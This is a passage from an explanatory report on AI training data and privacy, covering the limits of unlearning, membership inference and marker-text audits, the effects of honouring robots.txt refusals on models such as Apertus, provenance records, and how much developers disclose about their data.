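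In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 removal methods, mainly on personal details from the Enron emails, about 500,000 messages that a US regulator made public. They asked the model for the details directly, then asked again after showing it a few examples of similar questions and answers, and finally gave it a little more training. Most methods had mainly changed the model's last layers and left traces of the data in the middle ones, so further training could bring it back. Even with one of the team's own improvements, which changed several layers at once, further training could still recover about 30% of the details.

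The study also found that unlearning can affect people who never asked for it. When a model forgot one person's details, it tended to forget other details that had changed its parameters in a similar direction during training. This did not depend on whether the two people had emailed each other. So a developer cannot assume that removing the designer's phone number will also remove the referees' numbers, or that it will leave strangers' details unchanged.

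Hu and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, who partly recovered forgotten general knowledge by storing a model's parameters less precisely. The same technique recovered little of the invented personal data that Hu and colleagues used, so a removal method that withstands one attack can still fail against another. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reviews studies in which people recovered forgotten information by rephrasing a question or translating it into another language.

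Newer methods try to remove the information from inside the model. Shkabrii and Plant (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, reduce the statistical link between the words to be forgotten and the internal signals the model uses to predict them. They also derive an upper limit on how much of the text the model can still reproduce exactly, which could give auditors something to measure. They tested the method on material including personal information, books and news articles, using models of up to 7 billion parameters, and showed that it can run on models ten times that size. The method would need to withstand attacks by other researchers before a developer could rely on it for deletion.

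For now, unlearning may add some protection beyond cleaning the datasets, filtering outputs and training the next model from scratch, but the developer should not describe it as erasure.

### How membership inference works

People can search some open datasets for their own data, but for most commercial models they can only examine the model's behaviour. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a particular document was in a model's training data. It works because models tend to predict text they have trained on slightly better than other text.

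The simplest measure is perplexity. The model reads the document and gives a probability to each token, based on the tokens before it. For a text of *L* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_L, the score is

```
perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L )
```

If the model gives every token in a document a probability of one in 20, the document's perplexity is 20. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the document better, which is evidence that the document was in the training data.

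Perplexity is weak evidence of whether a model was trained on a document because many other things affect it. A standard cover letter is easy to predict even if the model was never trained on it, while a poem can remain hard to predict after training. Large models are also usually trained on each document only a few times among trillions of tokens, so each one has little effect on the model. A document that the developer left out may still have low perplexity because other pages quote it.

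Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, found that perplexity reveals little about whether a text was in a model's pretraining data. They tested Pythia-6.9B, an open model, on scientific papers known to be either in or out of its training data. Given one randomly chosen paper of each kind, perplexity identified the one in the training data about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of the papers outside the training data, it correctly flagged 4.2% of those in it.

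### Combining passages into a test for documents

Niu and colleagues improve on perplexity by looking for the few passages in a document that the model predicts unusually well. They split each paper into eight passages and score each one in several ways, including by perplexity and by its least predictable tokens. They then combine these into one score per passage, using weights learned from documents known to be in or out of the training data.

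Next, they compare each passage with passages from documents the model has never seen. The result is a p-value, roughly the share of unseen passages that look at least as much like training data as the tested passage does. A p-value of 0.001 means the passage looks more like training data than nearly all the unseen ones, while 0.5 means it is typical of them.

Niu and colleagues convert each passage's p-value *p* into cot(π*p*) before averaging, so that the other passages don't hide a single revealing one. Suppose one passage in a document has a p-value of 0.001 and the other seven have 0.5. The p-values average 0.44, which looks ordinary. The converted values are 318 for the revealing passage and 0 for each of the others, so they average about 40, which makes the document stand out.

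Finally, to control the rate of false accusations, they compare the document's score with the scores of another set of unseen documents they had set aside. If there are 99 documents in this set and the suspect document scores higher than all of them, its p-value is 1 in 100. An auditor who accuses only documents at that level will wrongly accuse at most 1% of the documents that were not in the training data, provided that the comparison documents are similar to them.

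At a 1% false alarm rate, the test detected 15.6% of the papers in Pythia's training data, nearly four times as many as perplexity alone. It detected 53.5% of the medical questions and answers that the researchers had used to fine-tune a smaller model. That model was trained on those records twice in a much smaller training run, which probably left stronger traces. Chatbot users may therefore have a better chance of detecting the use of their chats in post-training than the designer has of detecting a scraped résumé.

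The method also works better on collections than on single documents. When half the papers in a collection were in the training data, it detected a difference from unseen papers in about 75% of collections of 30 papers and in all collections of 100. But when it was used to identify individual papers, with no more than 10% of the identifications wrong on average, it found fewer than 10% of the papers that the model had trained on. A publisher could therefore use it to show that a developer probably trained on its archive, but a person with one document would usually learn nothing from it.

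### What an auditor needs

To use the test, an auditor must be able to submit a text and get the model's probability for every token in it. The auditor does not need the parameters, but an ordinary chat window is not enough. Some of the scores also require the probabilities of all possible next tokens. To audit fine-tuning, the auditor also needs access to the model from before it was fine-tuned.

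The auditor needs some documents known to have been in the training data and others known not to have been. The developer could supply them, but it might be the party under suspicion. Niu and colleagues suggest using old Wikipedia articles, which are likely to have been in the training data, for the first group and texts written after the model's release for the second. But they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that texts from different periods differ in style and subject, so a test could mistake an old document for a training document.

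Poorly chosen comparison documents can raise the error rate above the promised level. When the researchers used a comparison set with too many long medical answers, more than 10% of the accusations were wrong in collections where few records were members. An auditor testing the designer's résumé would need other résumés of a similar age, length and profession, and would have to be sure the developer had not trained on them.

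### Why most alarms can be false

Most alarms can be wrong even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose an auditor tests a million documents, of which 1%, or 10,000, were in the training data. If the test catches 10% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 1,000 documents correctly and 9,900 wrongly.

| | In the training data | Not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 10,000 | 990,000 |
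| Flagged | 1,000 | 9,900 |

Only 1,000 of the 10,900 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. With the 15.6% detection rate from the Pythia test, this would rise to only about 14%. If half the million documents had been in the training data, 91% of the original test's alarms would be correct. An alarm is therefore much more convincing when there is already good reason to suspect that a document was used, such as a server log showing that the developer's crawler fetched the page.

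A negative result is even less useful to the designer. The Pythia test misses most of the documents that were in the training data, so a document it does not flag may well have been there. This makes membership inference a poor way to confirm a deletion. Chen and colleagues tried a common membership score before and after unlearning. It ranked documents about equally badly both times, at 0.436 and 0.424, where guessing would give 0.5, so it did not show that the model had changed.

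### Marker texts

Zhang, Das and colleagues, whose 2024 paper the EDPB cites, argue that membership inference cannot prove that a model was trained on someone's data. The main obstacle is the lack of a reliable comparison group. Site owners can create one by planting a marker text, an invented passage that appears nowhere else.

An owner could generate 100 random sentences in the same way, pick one at random to publish on the site, and keep the other 99 private. After a developer releases a model, the owner measures the model's perplexity on all 100. If the model never trained on the published sentence, that sentence has a 1% chance of having the lowest perplexity. The comparison is fair because the owner picked the published sentence at random, so the sentences do not differ in age or style.

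A website's owner can also use marker texts to test whether a developer respects a refusal. The owner blocks the developer's crawler, then publishes a new marker. If a later model recognises it, the developer obtained the page after the refusal, though possibly from someone else's copy.

Planting a marker sentence has practical drawbacks. A sentence that appears only once is as hard to detect in a model as any other text, so the owner may have to repeat it on many pages. The developer's software may then remove it as a duplicate or as low-quality text. The owner also needs access to the model's probabilities, and must plant the marker before the crawler comes. The designer could do this on a personal website, but the passer-by has no page to put a marker on.

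Researchers can also use planted markers to test unlearning. They alter some training examples in a known way, train a model on them, apply an unlearning method and look for traces of the alterations. Shkabrii and Plant note that the altered examples can remain detectable after unlearning. A developer could include this test in its own deletion process, since it controls the training data and can plant as many markers as it needs.

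### Court-ordered disclosure

A court can avoid the statistical problems by ordering a developer to disclose its records. In GEMA's case against Suno, the Munich court ordered the company to disclose the scale of its use, according to Conventus Law. Records can show which works a developer copied and when, something no test of a model's outputs can do reliably.

Such orders are hard for most individuals to get. GEMA is a large organisation that has lawyers and enforces its members' copyrights, and its case concerned only six compositions. The designer might be able to sue over the résumé, but the cost would probably far exceed any damages. The passer-by has no copyright to enforce.

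A complaint to a data protection regulator is more realistic for both of them. The regulator can demand the developer's documentation, which the EDPB says should ideally include the source addresses and the results of any memorisation tests. If the developer has kept the address and fingerprint of every item, the regulator can use them to check that the newspaper's photograph is gone from each stored dataset.

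## How refusals change what a model learns

Removing one festival photograph or one résumé makes no measurable difference to a model that learns from billions of items. Refusals can change a model only when many similar pages are missing from the training data, for instance because most large newspapers block the same crawlers. Developers who honour refusals will want to know how this affects the model's abilities, and anyone interested in alignment will also want to know whether it changes the model's values.

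### Two models, with and without refused pages

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained two language models that differed only in whether their data included pages from sites that refuse AI crawlers. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages from Common Crawl, and checked each site's robots.txt file from January 2025. If the file barred AI crawlers such as GPTBot or CCBot, they left the site's pages out of one model's data, even pages that Common Crawl had collected before the site refused. This removed 8% of the text.

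Both models had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, so other pages replaced the refused ones in the filtered model's training data. On ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the filtered model averaged 42.8% and the unfiltered model 42.5%, which is not a meaningful difference. The filtered model scored more than five points higher on one test, and it is hard to see why losing data would help, so the individual scores must be noisy.

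Models this small are also a poor test of whether knowledge is lost, because they have learned so little to begin with. Both models scored 32.0% on MMLU, a widely used four-option multiple-choice exam, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers acknowledge that larger models memorise more and that the gap may differ for them.

Fan and colleagues did find that the filtered model was worse in narrower areas, namely questions about facts from tables and lists and questions altered to mislead a model. They suggest that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims.

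Medicine showed the clearest loss. The team took a filtered model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without refused pages from medical sites such as WebMD and JAMA Network. Adding these pages raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of health and science questions from 44.5% to 46.9%. Refused pages from news sites, or from mathematics and science sites, had no consistent effect. Medicine may have stood out partly because the medical sites supplied about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion from the news sites and 1.4 billion from the mathematics and science sites.

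Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers altogether, including those that had not refused. This took out another 4% of the text, but the average score was almost the same as before, at 42.6%. One reason is that other sites republish the news, so the model can still learn about world events from the copies. In the unfiltered data, 0.354% of documents shared a long passage with a page from the New York Times website. After the filtering, which excluded the newspaper's own site, 0.267% still did, a drop of only about a quarter.

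Honouring refusals slightly reduced copying. When the team gave each model the opening of a New York Times article, the longest passage the filtered model reproduced from the original was about 8% shorter on average. The filtered model also answered slightly fewer questions about the articles correctly.

### Apertus

Three of the researchers who made this comparison also lead the Swiss Apertus project, which applies the same rule on a much larger scale. They had an interest in finding that the rule lowers a model's performance only slightly, although they also published the losses on medical topics.

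In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. To find refusals, they listed the million domains that supplied the most English text and the million that supplied the most text in other languages. If a domain's robots.txt refused AI crawlers in January 2025, they deleted its pages from every crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest. They kept the pages of any site whose robots.txt they could not retrieve. The lists also leave out the smallest sites, so a blogger who began refusing in 2024 may still be in the data.

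The table gives average scores, in per cent, for the Apertus models and some models of similar size before post-training. OLMo 2 is fully open, meaning its developers publish the training data as well as the parameters. The developers of Llama and Qwen publish only the parameters.

| Model | Language understanding | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64.0 | 51.6 |
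| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 58.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 |

The small Apertus model performs competitively, but the large one scores nearly 8 points below Llama on facts and nearly 14 below Qwen, and even the much smaller OLMo 2 beats it. Refusals may not be the cause, because Apertus differs from the other models in many ways. About 40% of its data is not in English, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that a tight schedule kept them from working out the best learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the model. Refusals could still contribute, since a large model can store facts that appear on only a few pages and would lose more when those pages are removed. Isolating their effect would require repeating Fan and colleagues' comparison with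 models of this size.

A successor, described in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), came out in July 2026. Its developers trained the existing models on another 2 to 4 trillion tokens, added images and sound, and again applied refusals to older crawls. They report that the 8-billion-parameter version leads fully open models of its size on knowledge tests and follows instructions better than any model they compared it with, but that fully open models still trail those whose developers publish only the parameters. Ibrahim (2026), in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*, reports more than four million downloads but also weaknesses on key tasks. In the release announcement from ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026), one of the project's leaders says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models". Apertus is good evidence that a developer can honour refusals and still build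 a useful model, but it doesn't show how much a frontier company would lose by doing so.

According to Swiss AI's model card *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the team responds to deletion requests by updating its filters and releasing new parameters at least twice a year. But version 1.5 began from the parameters of version 1.0, so it may retain what version 1.0 learned from sites that started refusing after January 2025. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) promises Apertus 2 in "months, not years". Apertus 2 will help these sites only if it is trained from scratch.

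### Training only on openly licensed text

A developer can go further and use only works that are in the public domain or whose owners have released them under an open licence. Apertus follows this rule for code but not for web pages. It therefore leaves out code whose author never chose a licence, but includes blogs whose authors have never thought about robots.txt.

Kandpal and colleagues tested the stricter rule for text in 2025. They assembled the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed and public-domain material such as research papers, code, books and encyclopaedias, and used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma. The models performed about as well as Meta's first two generations of Llama at the same size, both from 2023. That is a respectable result for a small research project, but it doesn't show whether openly licensed text would be enough for a much larger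 model.

Open licences cover the copyright in a picture but not the rights of the people shown in it. Openly licensed collections also contain plenty of writing by academics, programmers and encyclopaedia editors, but comparatively little by people describing everyday problems such as a dispute with a landlord.

### Why the remaining news may be less reliable

Refusals also affect whose writing a model learns from, and in news they seem to exclude more careful authors disproportionately. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely barred at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The gap had grown quickly since September 2023, when the figures were 23%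 and 4.6%.

Suppose a news sample contains 90 reputable sites and 10 misinformation sites, all of the same size and all with a robots.txt file. If a developer drops every site that bars any AI crawler, 40% of the reputable sites remain (36) and 90.9% of the misinformation sites (about 9). The misinformation share is then

```
9.09 / (9.09 + 36) = 20.2%
```

so it has doubled from 10%. The starting share hardly affects this. If misinformation made up 1% of the sample, it would rise to about 2.2%.

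Few developers would exclude a site because it blocks someone else's crawler. The table repeats the calculation for developers who follow only the rules for one crawler, using the rates that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found in May 2025.

| Refusals honoured | Reputable sites left | Misinformation sites left | Misinformation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Rules against CCBot | 46.5 | 9.7 | 17% |
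| Rules against GPTBot | 42.7 | 9.5 | 18% |
| Rules against any AI crawler | 36 | 9.1 | 20% |

The amount of misinformation falls slightly in all of these cases, but its share rises because so much reliable news disappears. A developer who accepts having less news will therefore train the model on no more false stories than before, but one who keeps the amount of news fixed by taking more from the remaining sites will train it on about twice as many.

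Quality filtering is one of several things that would weaken the shift in practice. Most developers do this, and the Apertus team kept only the top third, later the top tenth, of its web text in the major languages. Such filters probably remove a good deal of junk, but they select for structured, knowledge-rich writing, so a fluent article with invented facts may well pass.

Companies that can pay for licences get reputable news back, so the shift would fall mainly on universities and small firms that honour refusals and can't afford licences. A developer that applies refusals only when it crawls also keeps the news it collected before 2023, when few publishers refused. Some sites refuse by blocking crawlers at the server. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested for these blocks by sending requests under the crawlers' names, and found that 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation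 sites blocked ClaudeBot. Honouring these blocks alone would therefore leave the mix of reputable and misinformation sites almost unchanged.

News is a small part of most training data, and republished stories fill some of the gap left by refusals. Still, the filtered model in Fan and colleagues' experiment was worse at spotting altered facts, as one would expect if reliable reporting were missing from its training data. The result comes from one pair of small models and needs to be replicated.

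### Whose writing disappears

Fan and colleagues sorted their pages by topic and format before and after filtering. The overall mix barely changed, but the share of news articles and of science and technology pages fell somewhat, while the share of personal blogs rose. This fits the idea that refusing takes staff and know-how. In July 2024, a month after press reports that Perplexity's crawler was ignoring robots.txt, 26 news sites changed their rules from partly blocking it to blocking it completely. Someone at those sites was following the industry news and knew which file to edit, unlike most people who write personal blogs.

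When refusing takes resources, honouring refusals mostly protects professional publishers. The model then learns a little more from people who never heard they could refuse. These people gain some influence over the model without asking for it, and they are less protected from it than a newspaper is.

Apertus lost a larger share of its English text than of its text in other languages. If a dataset began with equal amounts of both, losing 8% of the English text and 4% of the non-English text would raise the non-English share from 50% to about 51%.

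The danger is greater for a small language in which one company runs many of the websites. If a platform hosting a fifth of the language's web text switched on a refusal for all its customers, a developer who honoured it would lose that fifth at once. English has plenty of other pages to replace the lost text, but a small language may not. Quality filters would help little either, because the Apertus team found too little text to apply them beyond the 20 languages with the most data.

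Defaults also remove pages of a particular kind. The Czech and Slovak refusals that Lawenda traced to a platform came mostly from online shops, so a model would lose product descriptions rather than political argument. But 81% of the Czech refusals on Lawenda's lists and 75% of the Slovak ones took the form of a Content Signal. A filter that looks only for rules against named crawlers, as the first Apertus filter did, would miss these.

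A developer can correct for such losses by training more than once on similar pages that nobody has refused. Repetition makes the model more likely to memorise those pages, which could harm the people who appear on them. Apertus reduces this risk with Goldfish loss, a method that skips about 2% of the text's tokens when adjusting the model, so that it never learns a whole passage word for word. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that Apertus reproduced very little even of passages it had seen 128 times.

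### Whether refusals change a model's values

None of these studies measured whether honouring refusals changed a model's values. Fan and colleagues tested knowledge and copying. The Apertus team did not train a matching model on the refused pages, and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues studied websites and make no claims about how models behave. Opt-outs could still have this effect, because changes in training data can alter a model's values.

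At present levels, refusals probably have little effect on what a model learns, because filtering out the sites that refuse hardly changed the mix of topics. The effect could be larger on subjects where those sites supply most of the careful writing, such as medicine and current politics.

Post-training could also hide an effect of refusals. For controversial subjects, the Apertus team wrote a charter of 11 principles, such as preventing harm and keeping humans in control. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, scored possible answers by how well they followed the charter, and the team trained Apertus to favour answers with high scores. For example, if pretraining on fewer newspapers had made the model give slightly less weight to privacy, this stage might have corrected that before anyone noticed.

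Using Qwen3-32B as a judge may also have let refused data influence Apertus indirectly. Qwen3-32B's developers have not published its training data, so it may have learned from sites that Apertus left out.

The charter offers people who refuse another way to be heard. The team asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each principle, and on average 97.3% of those with an opinion agreed. This high agreement has limited significance because few people would object to "clear, accurate, and useful responses", and respondents could only rate principles the team had already written.

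An experiment could measure the effect on values directly. It would need several versions of one model, all with the same number of training tokens and identical post-training.

| Version | Pages left out | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | The starting point |
| B | All pages from sites that refuse | The effect of today's refusals, compared with A |
| C | As much text as in B, chosen at random | Whether B differs because of who refused, or only because pages are missing |
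| D | All pages from sites that refuse, and all other reputable news | What could happen if refusals keep spreading |

The researchers would train each version several times from different random starting points, because two models can differ by chance even if their data is the same. They would then give every model the same choices between competing values, in several wordings and languages. One question might be whether to publish a private person's address to settle a public dispute. They should test the models before and after post-training, to see whether post-training removes any effect.

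Suppose versions A and C favour privacy in 61% of such choices and version B does so in 57%. The refusals have probably changed the model if repeated runs of one version differ by about one point, but if those runs differ by five points, the experiment has not shown an effect, because the four-point gap is within the normal variation between runs.

Models with 1.5 billion parameters may be too weak to answer such questions consistently, so the researchers would need larger ones, and training a dozen of those from scratch is expensive. They could avoid most of the cost by using Fan and colleagues' shortcut, which is to train one model without the refused pages, copy it, and continue training some copies with those pages and others without them. This would probably understate the effect, because the refused pages would be added only at the end of training.

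## Recording where training data came from

A developer can leave refused pages out of a training run, or put them back for an experiment, only if it knows which site each page came from. Provenance is the record of where data came from, who made it, on what terms the developer obtained it, and how it changed afterwards. Someone who objects needs this record to find out what happened to their data, and an auditor needs it to check the developer's answer.

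### A record for one web page

The table shows a possible record for the newspaper page with the festival photograph. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | One article and one photograph, with a fingerprint of each |
| Source | Page address and image address, from Common Crawl's August 2022 release |
| Dates | Published 14 August 2022, crawled 16 August 2022, added to the dataset 3 March 2023 |
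| Authors | A staff reporter and a freelance photographer |
| People shown or named | The mayor and about 30 others, none of them contacted |
| Licence | All rights reserved |
| Consent signals at collection | robots.txt allowed CCBot, no AI signal found, terms of service not checked |
| Later signals | robots.txt barred CCBot and GPTBot from 9 October 2023 |
| Filters | Passed language and quality filters, two duplicates deleted, 26 faces blurred |
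| Training runs | Model A, pretraining, started January 2024 |
| Removals | Passer-by objected 2 June 2025, photograph deleted from the dataset 20 June 2025, Model A unchanged |

The dates matter most to anyone checking whether the developer respected a refusal. Common Crawl copied the page while the newspaper's robots.txt file still allowed it, but the developer trained Model A three months after the newspaper had barred both crawlers. The developer either did not check again or ignored what it found. Without the dates, an auditor could not tell this case from one in which the newspaper refused only after training.

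The fingerprint is necessary because, as Lee and colleagues point out, whoever controls an image's address can later put a different image there. "No signal found" and "not checked" also need separate entries, because only the first shows that the curator looked.

Software can fill in most of this table. Common Crawl archives robots.txt files as well as pages, so a curator can often look up an old signal years later. The records also need little storage. At 1,000 bytes each, records for the 9.7 billion documents left after Olmo 3's developers removed duplicates would take up 9.7 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Authors, licences and the people in a picture are much harder to record because many pages do not identify them. When a page does not, a curator should mark the field "unknown" instead of guessing.

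The record can itself expose people. An entry showing that someone objected to a photograph draws attention to the photograph, so a developer should keep the list of objections private and publish only totals.

None of these fields records why the developer wanted newspaper pages or why its quality filter let this one through. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that such reasons decide whose data ends up in a dataset. Curators work by trial and error, then write documentation that makes the process look orderly and hides the points where somebody could have objected. A dated log, written as the team makes each decision, would fix part of this. It might show that the team considered leaving out pictures of crowds but decided against it because too few images would remain.

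### Tools for recording provenance

Developers and researchers already have several tools that cover parts of such a record.

| Tool | What it records or finds | Who can use it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | The curator's written answers about a dataset | Anyone | Describes the dataset as a whole, not single items |
| Croissant | A dataset's files, structure and licence, in a form software can read | Engineers and dataset search engines | Contains little about individual people |
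| Data Provenance Initiative audits | Sources and licences that researchers traced by hand | Developers choosing a dataset | Covers licences, not the consent of people in the data |
| Content credentials | Who made and edited a file | Anyone with a checking tool | Most files have none |
| Full-text search | Every place where a phrase occurs | Anyone, if the corpus is open | The person must know what to search for |
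| OLMoTrace | Training text that matches a model's answer word for word | Users of the Olmo models | Misses paraphrases |

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), Gebru and colleagues proposed documenting datasets with datasheets like those that come with electronic components. The curator answers a standard list of questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and who maintains it. Several questions concern the people in the data, including whether the curator notified them, whether they consented, and whether they can withdraw consent. A curator of scraped data would usually have to answer "no" to all three. These answers are useful, but they do not help a particular person find out whether they are in the dataset.

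In 2024, the industry consortium MLCommons released Croissant, a standard machine-readable format for describing datasets. A developer's program can read the licence field and skip every dataset that forbids commercial use. An optional extension has fields for how the curator collected the data and whether it contains sensitive personal information. Automation makes accuracy more important, because a program will act on a wrong licence that a person might have questioned.

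Datasets are often listed with the wrong licence. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, the research group behind Longpre and colleagues' study of robots.txt files, audited more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly ones for post-training. It traced each dataset to its creators and compared their licence with the one listed on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted more than 70% of licences and had error rates above 50%, partly because uploaders often copied the licence of the accompanying code, which may be much more permissive than the data's.

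A correct licence can still mislead, because a curator can put an open licence on a collection without owning anything in it. In a 2024 audit of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets, the Data Provenance Initiative found restrictive licences on fewer than a third of the datasets, but over 80% of the source material in widely used datasets was barred from commercial use. A developer who reads only the finished dataset's licence will therefore miss most of the restrictions.

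Content credentials avoid this problem by attaching the record to the file itself. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program adds a statement of who made the file and how it changed, then signs it cryptographically so that anyone can detect later tampering. A photographer can include a statement that AI developers may not train on the picture. The signature shows who made the statement but doesn't prove that it is true, and many websites strip the credentials when someone uploads a file. The credentials also record only the wishes of whoever made the picture, so the passer-by at the festival cannot add a refusal.

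### Searching a corpus and tracing an answer

If a developer publishes its training text, other people can search it. The search tool infini-gram first lists every position in the text, sorted by the words that begin there. To find a phrase, it checks the middle of the list to determine which half must contain the phrase, then repeats. Each step halves the list, so finding a phrase among 5.9 trillion tokens, the amount used to pretrain the Olmo 3 models, would take about 43 steps. All the occurrences are next to each other in the list, so the program can also count them immediately.

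The designer could search for the phone number on the résumé and see every document that contains it. A hosted tool such as infini-gram's website requires no programming. But the search is exact, so it would miss the number if the spaces were in different places. It also cannot find a number that appears only inside an image.

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its open Olmo models, searches a model's answer for the longest stretches that also occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the stretches with the least common wording, since a phrase like "in the middle of the" would match millions of unrelated pages. It then retrieves documents containing those stretches, ranks them by how closely they relate to the conversation, and highlights the matches, all within seconds.

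Suppose a chatbot gives out a designer's home address. OLMoTrace could show that the same line appears in a training document from a résumé site, which the designer could then cite in an objection. The match would not prove that the model learned the line from that document, because another copy may have had more influence, or the model may have put the words together from several sources. Testing whether a document caused an answer requires attribution methods, which estimate how the answer would change if the document had not been in the training data.

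### How much developers disclose

These tools are of little use for most commercial models, because developers keep the data private. The most detailed comparison of what companies disclose is in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025. No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026. The index gives a company one point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses. Twelve concern how the company acquired its data, such as the name of its crawler and how to refuse it. Another five cover the data's size, languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can access or recreate it. The table shows the share of these points that each company earned.

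| Company | Acquiring data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. The index also found that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and others did not explain whether deleting a user's data would remove it from the training data. A user could therefore have a deletion request approved and still not know whether the company would train on their old chats.

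Some of these scores are probably out of date. The index assessed models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, before the California and EU laws requiring summaries took effect. According to Stanford CRFM, 30% of invited companies agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. One company that declined told the researchers it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

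In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) offer more recent evidence, though only for models whose parameters anyone can download. They applied 24 of the index's criteria to the pretraining of 41 releases, the latest from 2026. The 14 fully open releases averaged 16.1 points out of 24, while the other 27 averaged 5.2. Developers disclosed the amount of data for 23 of those 27, but for only five did they adequately describe how they had acquired it.

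Newer models were often less well documented than older ones. When Islam and Zaman compared 24 releases with their predecessors, the documentation score fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Meta's report on the first Llama listed its data sources and the share of training text from each, but the reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 had no equivalent list. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. A company may have kept using the same data without mentioning it, so a lower score does not prove that it deliberately withheld anything. Either way, people have less information about whether a new model used their page. Islam and Zaman suggest that developers state in each release which earlier descriptions still apply, which would take almost no effort.

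The scoring has weaknesses. A language model assigned the initial scores, and both researchers then checked every one, but the second researcher saw the first's decisions. The sample is also mostly models with a technical report, so it probably overstates how well developers document their models in general. Other recent counts are similarly low. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for Germany's public sector, found that developers had fully documented how they selected and prepared the data for only 7 of 39 models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of the data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

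### Reasons for secrecy

Companies and their defenders give three main reasons for keeping training data secret: trade secrets, lawsuits and privacy.

xAI has put the trade-secret argument before a court. It sued California in December 2025 over the state's disclosure law, arguing that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Swift (2026), in *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance*, reports that xAI compares the information to the formula for Coca-Cola, while the law's supporters compare it to an ingredient label.

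In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge accepted that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret but found xAI's claims too general. The company had not alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual, and had acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping data. The judge also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free-speech grounds, so the law could still be overturned. An appeal court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

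The trade-secret argument is convincing for some information. A company may spend millions finding out how much code to mix with how much prose, and a rival could copy the answer in an afternoon. The argument is much weaker for the fact that the company crawled a particular newspaper, since rivals can crawl it too. It hardly applies when one person asks about one page, because competitors would learn almost nothing from the answer. A rival could reconstruct the full list by sending millions of such requests, but a limit on the number of requests would prevent that. The advocacy group CAIDP makes a more basic objection in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secret.

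Fear of lawsuits is probably the more important reason. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* notes that copyright cases discourage companies from disclosing their data. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. Where the law is unsettled, even a company that expects to win has reason to avoid giving opponents a list of the works it used. But this doesn't justify the secrecy to the people in the data, because it hides the evidence they would need to enforce their rights.

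Privacy is a good reason not to publish the data itself. If OpenAI released its full training set, anyone could search it for home addresses. But this reason does not apply to a list of websites, a description of the filters or the number of removal requests, which can all be published without identifying anyone.

IBM's perfect score on data shows that a company can disclose far more than most do. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which want to know about legal risks before they buy, and it does not compete for the most capable model. OpenAI would give up more by disclosing as much. Still, some differences are hard to explain by competition or legal risk. Anthropic and OpenAI face similar rivals and lawsuits, yet Anthropic earned three times as many points for describing how it acquired its data.

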